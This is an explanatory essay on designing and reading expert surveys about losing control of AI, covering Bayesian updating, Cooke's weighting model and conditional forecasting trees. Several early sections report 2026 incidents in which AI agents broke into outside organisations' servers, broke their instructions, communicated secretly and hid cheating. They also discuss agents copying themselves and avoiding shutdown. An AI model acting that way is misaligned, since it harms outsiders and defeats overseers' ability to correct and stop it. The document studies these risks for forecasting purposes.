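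Karger's institute asked its sceptics and worried forecasters which events before 2030 would change their minds. It hoped to find a question whose answer would bring the groups together, but the answer to the best one was expected to narrow the 25-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

The event that would have changed the worried group's estimate of the risk most was a finding by an independent body such as METR that the best AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their own estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If it did not, consistency would require them to lower it only to about 0.09%. They expected to learn little from this test because they were almost sure the event would not happen.

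Warnings are harder to test when they apply only if safeguards aren't strengthened. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on protection. If no takeover happens, the safeguards may have worked, the agents may never have been capable of it, or they may have been capable and not tried.

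### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted without authorisation several times. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that an OpenAI system broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and that three Anthropic models broke into three other organisations during testing. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. By October, Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) was reporting that agents from four companies, including Google, had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year.

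Whether this supports the worried view depends on how likely each side had thought such incidents were. Suppose Lena and Marco agree that the incidents were 90% likely by now if AI will later cause a catastrophe, and 30% likely if it won't. Lena should then raise her estimate of a catastrophe from 1% to about 3%, and Marco should raise his from 10% to 25%.

But the incidents are only weak evidence about whose original figures were right. Lena's imply a 30.6% chance of such incidents and Marco's a 36% chance, so the incidents favour Marco by a factor of only 1.18. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now put 54% on Marco. The incidents are much stronger evidence against someone who had thought them almost impossible. If that person had given them a 5% chance, they would favour Marco by about seven to one.

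The Hugging Face incident is not evidence against many optimists. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate held after the incident, a commentator who puts the chance of doom at exactly zero says he expects far crazier events. If he does, the incident is no evidence against his view. No later event could change his estimate either, because evidence cannot raise a probability of exactly zero.

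Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so these cases are poor evidence of how often ordinary products would do the same. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little sign that the agents in the Hugging Face case were acting of their own volition, and attributes their behaviour to tactics they had learned. It still finds reason for concern, because the agents broke their instructions, communicated secretly and hid their cheating. For the question of control, this behaviour matters more than whether the agents had anything like intentions, because a system that hides what it is doing is harder to correct whatever the cause.

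The incidents are therefore fairly strong evidence that current agents can exceed their instructions and damage outsiders, which is one part of the argument for concern. They are much weaker evidence that people will be unable to stop such agents, because an agent can break into a company's servers without being able to survive a determined attempt to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared before the summer, judged that AI systems showed early signs of relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

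The response to the incidents also gives some support to people who expect society to correct its mistakes in time. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel had expected early disasters to prompt protective laws, and OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that recent events had done a lot to make the public and policymakers confront the risks.

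In their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that warnings are enough. They note that the hacks received far less media attention than an Anthropic researcher's later resignation and prediction of disaster. They also note that at least 11 high-level panels had recommended better pandemic preparations since 2009, mostly without result. Although they reject the extinction probabilities, they agree that governments spend far too little on protecting against catastrophes, and that Amodei's warning about swarms of agents deserves study.

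## How to design and read a survey about control of AI

A well-designed survey can show what experts mean by their answers, why they disagree and how well they forecast related events, but no survey can yet give a validated probability that people will keep control of AI.

### Defining the event and choosing the panel

The organiser should define the event first, because the other choices depend on it. For example, they could replace "losing control of AI" with "by the end of 2040, an AI system is still running 90 days after its developer or a national government ordered it to be shut down". This definition includes a loss of control that people survive and later reverse, which most existing surveys leave out. The survey needs a separate question about whether people still make the major decisions. People may disagree about some cases, such as when only an altered copy keeps running, so the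 organiser should name the judges and publish their rules in advance.

Survey results can change greatly with the choice of event. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters, some worried about AI and some sceptical, and asked when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Yet the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was only 20% at the end of the project.

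The panel should include people from several fields. An engineer may know whether a system can copy itself to other computers, but not whether a minister would order a shutdown or a company would obey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to challenge shared assumptions. It also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

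Organisers should report how many people declined. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) do this in *Forecasting AI Progress* for a Delphi survey on research priorities. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 finished. Suppose a survey about control had the same turnout, and 9 of the 12 put the risk above 10%. That is 75% of those who finished, but the share among all 32 could be anywhere from 28% to 91%. The organiser can narrow that range if those who declined answer one short question by email.

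### Asking the questions

The organiser should randomly assign each expert one of several wordings of the question. Suppose half the panel gives an average chance of 12% that people will lose control of AI. The other half gives an average chance of 80% that people will keep control, which implies a 20% chance of losing it. With a large panel, most of that eight-point gap must come from the wording. If the organiser had instead given each field a different wording, the gap could equally come from differences between the fields.

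A single percentage also doesn't show how much an expert knows. Lohn's paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side certainly has a star and three others might have one, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. Two experts may both answer 12%, but one may consider anything from 10% to 15% defensible and the other anything from 1% to 60%. Organisers should ask for that range as well as the best estimate.

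For quantities, such as the number of days a shutdown takes, survey designers can ask experts for low, middle and high values. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) also cautions against relying on single-number forecasts, because they are sometimes so far off that averaging more of them may never produce a stable result.

Experts should then give a separate probability for each combination of policy and speed of AI progress. Otherwise their answers mix their view of the danger with their guess about what governments will do. Three speeds and two policies, for example, make six questions. Each policy needs a concrete description, such as a law that bans releasing a model until an outside laboratory has shut it down in a test, because a phrase like "reasonable precautions" would mean something different to each expert. Experts should also say how likely each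 combination is, so that the organiser can calculate their overall probabilities.

Many questions should resolve within two years, so readers can check the forecasts while the survey still matters. For example, experts could forecast how many companies will report break-ins by AI agents, or how often new agents will ignore a stop command in a named test. In the Delphi survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts ranked checking partly unresolved forecasts among the field's highest priorities.

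Before the answers come in, the organiser should publish the baseline forecasts that the panel has to beat. An organiser who chooses the baseline afterwards can choose one that makes the panel look good.

The organiser should also question the same people each year and report their answers separately from those of new recruits, because a change in who is on the panel can otherwise look like a change in experts' opinions. It helps to question a random tenth of the panel again after an uneventful month, to see how much answers vary without news. If each person's answer typically moves by four points in that month, a three-point change in one expert's answer over a year means little.

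### Cooke's classical model

Organisers can use questions with known answers to give better forecasters more weight. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two co-authors proposed in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how it works:

1. Experts answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the true values or will learn them soon, but the experts do not.
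2. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.
3. The analyst counts how many true values fall into each of the four intervals these numbers create. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should average 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.
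4. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.
5. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
6. The analyst multiplies the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to their products.
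7. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions of real interest.

For the calibration score, the analyst first calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ*/*pₖ*)

where *N* is the number of test questions, *sₖ* is the share of true values in interval *k*, and *pₖ* is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% or 5%). The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds *T*. In the next example, three experts answer ten test questions and the cut-off is 0.05.

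| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 47% |
| Jonas | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 53% |
| Kavya | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0% |

Kavya gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fall outside them. Jonas is slightly less well calibrated than Ines but gets more weight because his ranges are narrower. Suppose their answers to the real question imply that a shutdown has a 10% (Ines), 4% (Jonas) and 40% (Kavya) chance of taking more than 30 days. Equal weights give a panel probability of 18%, and Cooke's weights give about 7%.

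### Whether the weights help

Many experts do badly on such tests. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, only 87 of 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. In one study, nine experts estimated the damage invasive species do in the Great Lakes. Their scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and only two received any weight when the answers were combined. The weighted and unweighted panels gave similar middle estimates, but the unweighted panel's ranges were 34% wider on average.

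In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers measured performance with the method's own score, on the same test questions used to set the weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, ran a fairer test on 49 later studies. They set the weights using about 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the resulting forecasts on the rest. The performance-weighted forecasts scored better than the equally weighted ones in 42 studies. They were slightly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54, but their narrower ranges made up for this. For single-number forecasts, a simple average of the experts' middle estimates typically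 missed by 1.65 times as much as the middle of the performance-weighted forecast.

This is good evidence that the weights help, but it comes from the method's developers, who still judged the forecasts by the method's own score. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection by Bolger and Rowe that ten test questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They estimate that it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. An organiser can address some of this doubt by publishing the results with both sets of weights.

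### Why good test questions about control are scarce

Test questions need to be close to the question the survey is meant to answer. General-knowledge questions do not work, because experts do no better on them than other people, and experts' answers to them do not predict how well they will do in their own field. Colson and Cooke suggest drawing test questions from forthcoming reports and unpublished data. For control of AI, the questions could be about the unpublished results of shutdown tests or how long companies took to contain recent incidents. But an expert who knows how today's agents respond to a stop command may not know how a much more capable system would respond.

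Control also depends on what governments, companies and criminals decide to do. Colson and Cooke warn that nobody may have expertise in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. If so, a test would identify the people who know current AI systems best, and the organiser would wrongly treat them as the best judges of control.

Test questions about AI are also likely to be related. If language models improve faster than expected, an expert can get ten questions wrong for that reason alone, but the standard calibration score treats these as ten separate errors. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found that in simulations with related questions, the score failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent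 ones. In Calleo's model, if the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, then however many questions a survey adds, they carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

Letting experts rate each other would be easier, but Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels that found such ratings matched the experts' experience and publications, not their performance.

### Trees of conditional questions

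Conditional trees are used to identify earlier events that would change people's minds about a distant one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute built them for AI. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person for events that would substantially change that estimate and were at least 10% likely, sometimes given an earlier event.

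The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions that a judge could settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much they could expect to learn from each question. A question scores low if its event is almost impossible, even if that event would completely change someone's mind.

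Each score is the amount a forecaster would learn from the answer to one question, as a percentage of what she would learn from being told the final answer. For example, a forecaster might put the risk at 25% and the chance of a breakthrough in AI safety at 20%. A breakthrough would lower her estimate of the risk to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. By the institute's measure, the question of whether the breakthrough happens would score roughly 5%.

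Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The best question overall, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, scored 6.3%, while the best popular question scored 0.28%.

The question in second place, with 3.6%, is directly relevant to control. It asks whether by 2030 AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months. These events could happen long before a catastrophe, and people could recognise them.

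These results show which questions eight people expected to find informative. Nobody can check before 2030 whether they change their minds as they predicted. The method is also laborious, as it took 24 interviews and a lot of question writing. Because the researchers asked about extinction, an organiser interested in control would have to build a new tree with loss of control as the final event. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the most informative questions, which could provide a larger sample.

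### Structured debate

The institute's 2023 project was an eight-week structured debate among 22 forecasters. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 worried participants were specialists. Both groups read background material, argued online and by video call, and looked for questions that would settle their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

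The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, whereas the worried group mostly wanted to know whether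 AI safety research was succeeding.

The project recruited the worried specialists through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, so other worried experts might respond differently. But if 80 hours of debate barely changed these people's views, a short exchange of comments is unlikely to produce a reliable consensus. Debate is more useful before the survey, when people who disagree can help write questions that both sides consider fair.

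### AI forecasters and simulated panels

ForecastBench, a standard benchmark, compares AI systems' forecasts with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Superforecasters were still ahead in February 2026. At that time, the median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. By mid-2026, the best AI systems roughly matched the superforecasters.

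Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives reasons not to make too much of this. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are reasonable. AI systems answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, and many are about weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. Organisers also test several systems every two weeks. If a system slightly weaker than the superforecasters has a 2% chance of beating their score in each test, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed.

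A survey on control would also need conditional forecasts, which AI systems were still bad at making in 2025. Questions about a policy's effects are even harder. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying these questions with the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

The long-range accuracy of AI forecasters is almost impossible to test so far, because models trained on recent text have been trained on the outcomes of most old forecasts. AI forecasters have also made the same errors as people about AI itself. In summer 2026 the leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI claimed a solution. For now, organisers could use AI forecasts as one of the baselines for near-term questions.

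Surveys can also use language models in place of human experts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran a Delphi survey with only language models on the panel to get probabilities for the claims in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to release. They consider the method reproducible and potentially more transparent than asking people. But they also found that 95% confidence in a conclusion based on seven independent claims requires 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). They doubt that anyone could reach this for claims about uncertain future events.

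A reproducible panel can give the same wrong answer every time, and fifty simulated experts based on one model will share most of that model's errors. Telling the model to adopt a different outlook may not help either. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that a model told to expect very fast AI progress raises all its AI estimates without working out what would follow from that progress.

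Organisers can use several different models and weight their answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that Cooke's weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. The advantage was clearer when some models were unreliable. Setting the weights still requires questions with known answers, which are as scarce for simulated experts as for real ones.

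### Reading a headline

Suppose a newspaper reports that "experts see 12% chance of losing control of AI". If the survey has a methods section, a reader can find most of the following there.

| Question | Answers that raise trust | Answers that lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as losing control, and by when? | A dated event, with named judges | No definition or no deadline |
| Who answered, and who declined? | Several fields, with a check on those who declined | Volunteers from one company or movement |
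| What kind of figure is the 12%? | A median or mean shown with the full spread | An average with no spread, or a share of votes |
| Did the wording matter? | Random wordings gave similar answers | Only one wording, or large differences |
| What did experts assume about policy? | Separate answers for described policies | No stated assumption |
| How accurate have these people been? | They beat published baselines on questions about control | No record, or only a record on other subjects |

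Suppose the organisers of a survey emailed 3,000 AI researchers, and 240 replied. The survey asked how likely humans are to permanently lose control of AI, with no deadline. The mean answer was 12% and the median was 3%. A random half of the respondents were told to assume no new laws, and their answers averaged 17%. The other half were told to assume strict testing, and theirs averaged 7%. None of the survey's questions can yet be checked against what happened.

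The 12% then averages answers about two different policies, so it doesn't estimate the risk under either one. Although the survey doesn't show whether the respondents are right, it still shows that half of them put the risk at 3% or less, that some put it far higher, and that they expect strict testing to cut the risk by more than half.

The same headline could come from a different survey. Suppose its organisers invited 90 experts from five fields, and 60 answered. Their median estimate was a 12% chance that, by 2040, an AI system will have kept running for 90 days after a shutdown order, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 25%. Changing the wording moved the median by two percentage points. Over two years, the panel beat the published baselines on 14 of 20 questions about AI incidents and shutdown tests. If the panel and the baselines were equally good and the questions unrelated,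 the panel would do at least this well by luck about 6% of the time.

This 12% deserves more trust, though the panel's record covers two years and the forecast runs to 2040. An official could reasonably use it to support funding shutdown tests, if the tests would be worth their cost whether the risk is 6% or 25%. It would be a poor basis for a costly restriction that is justified at 12% but not at 6%. Readers should ask the same questions about a headline figure of 0.1%.
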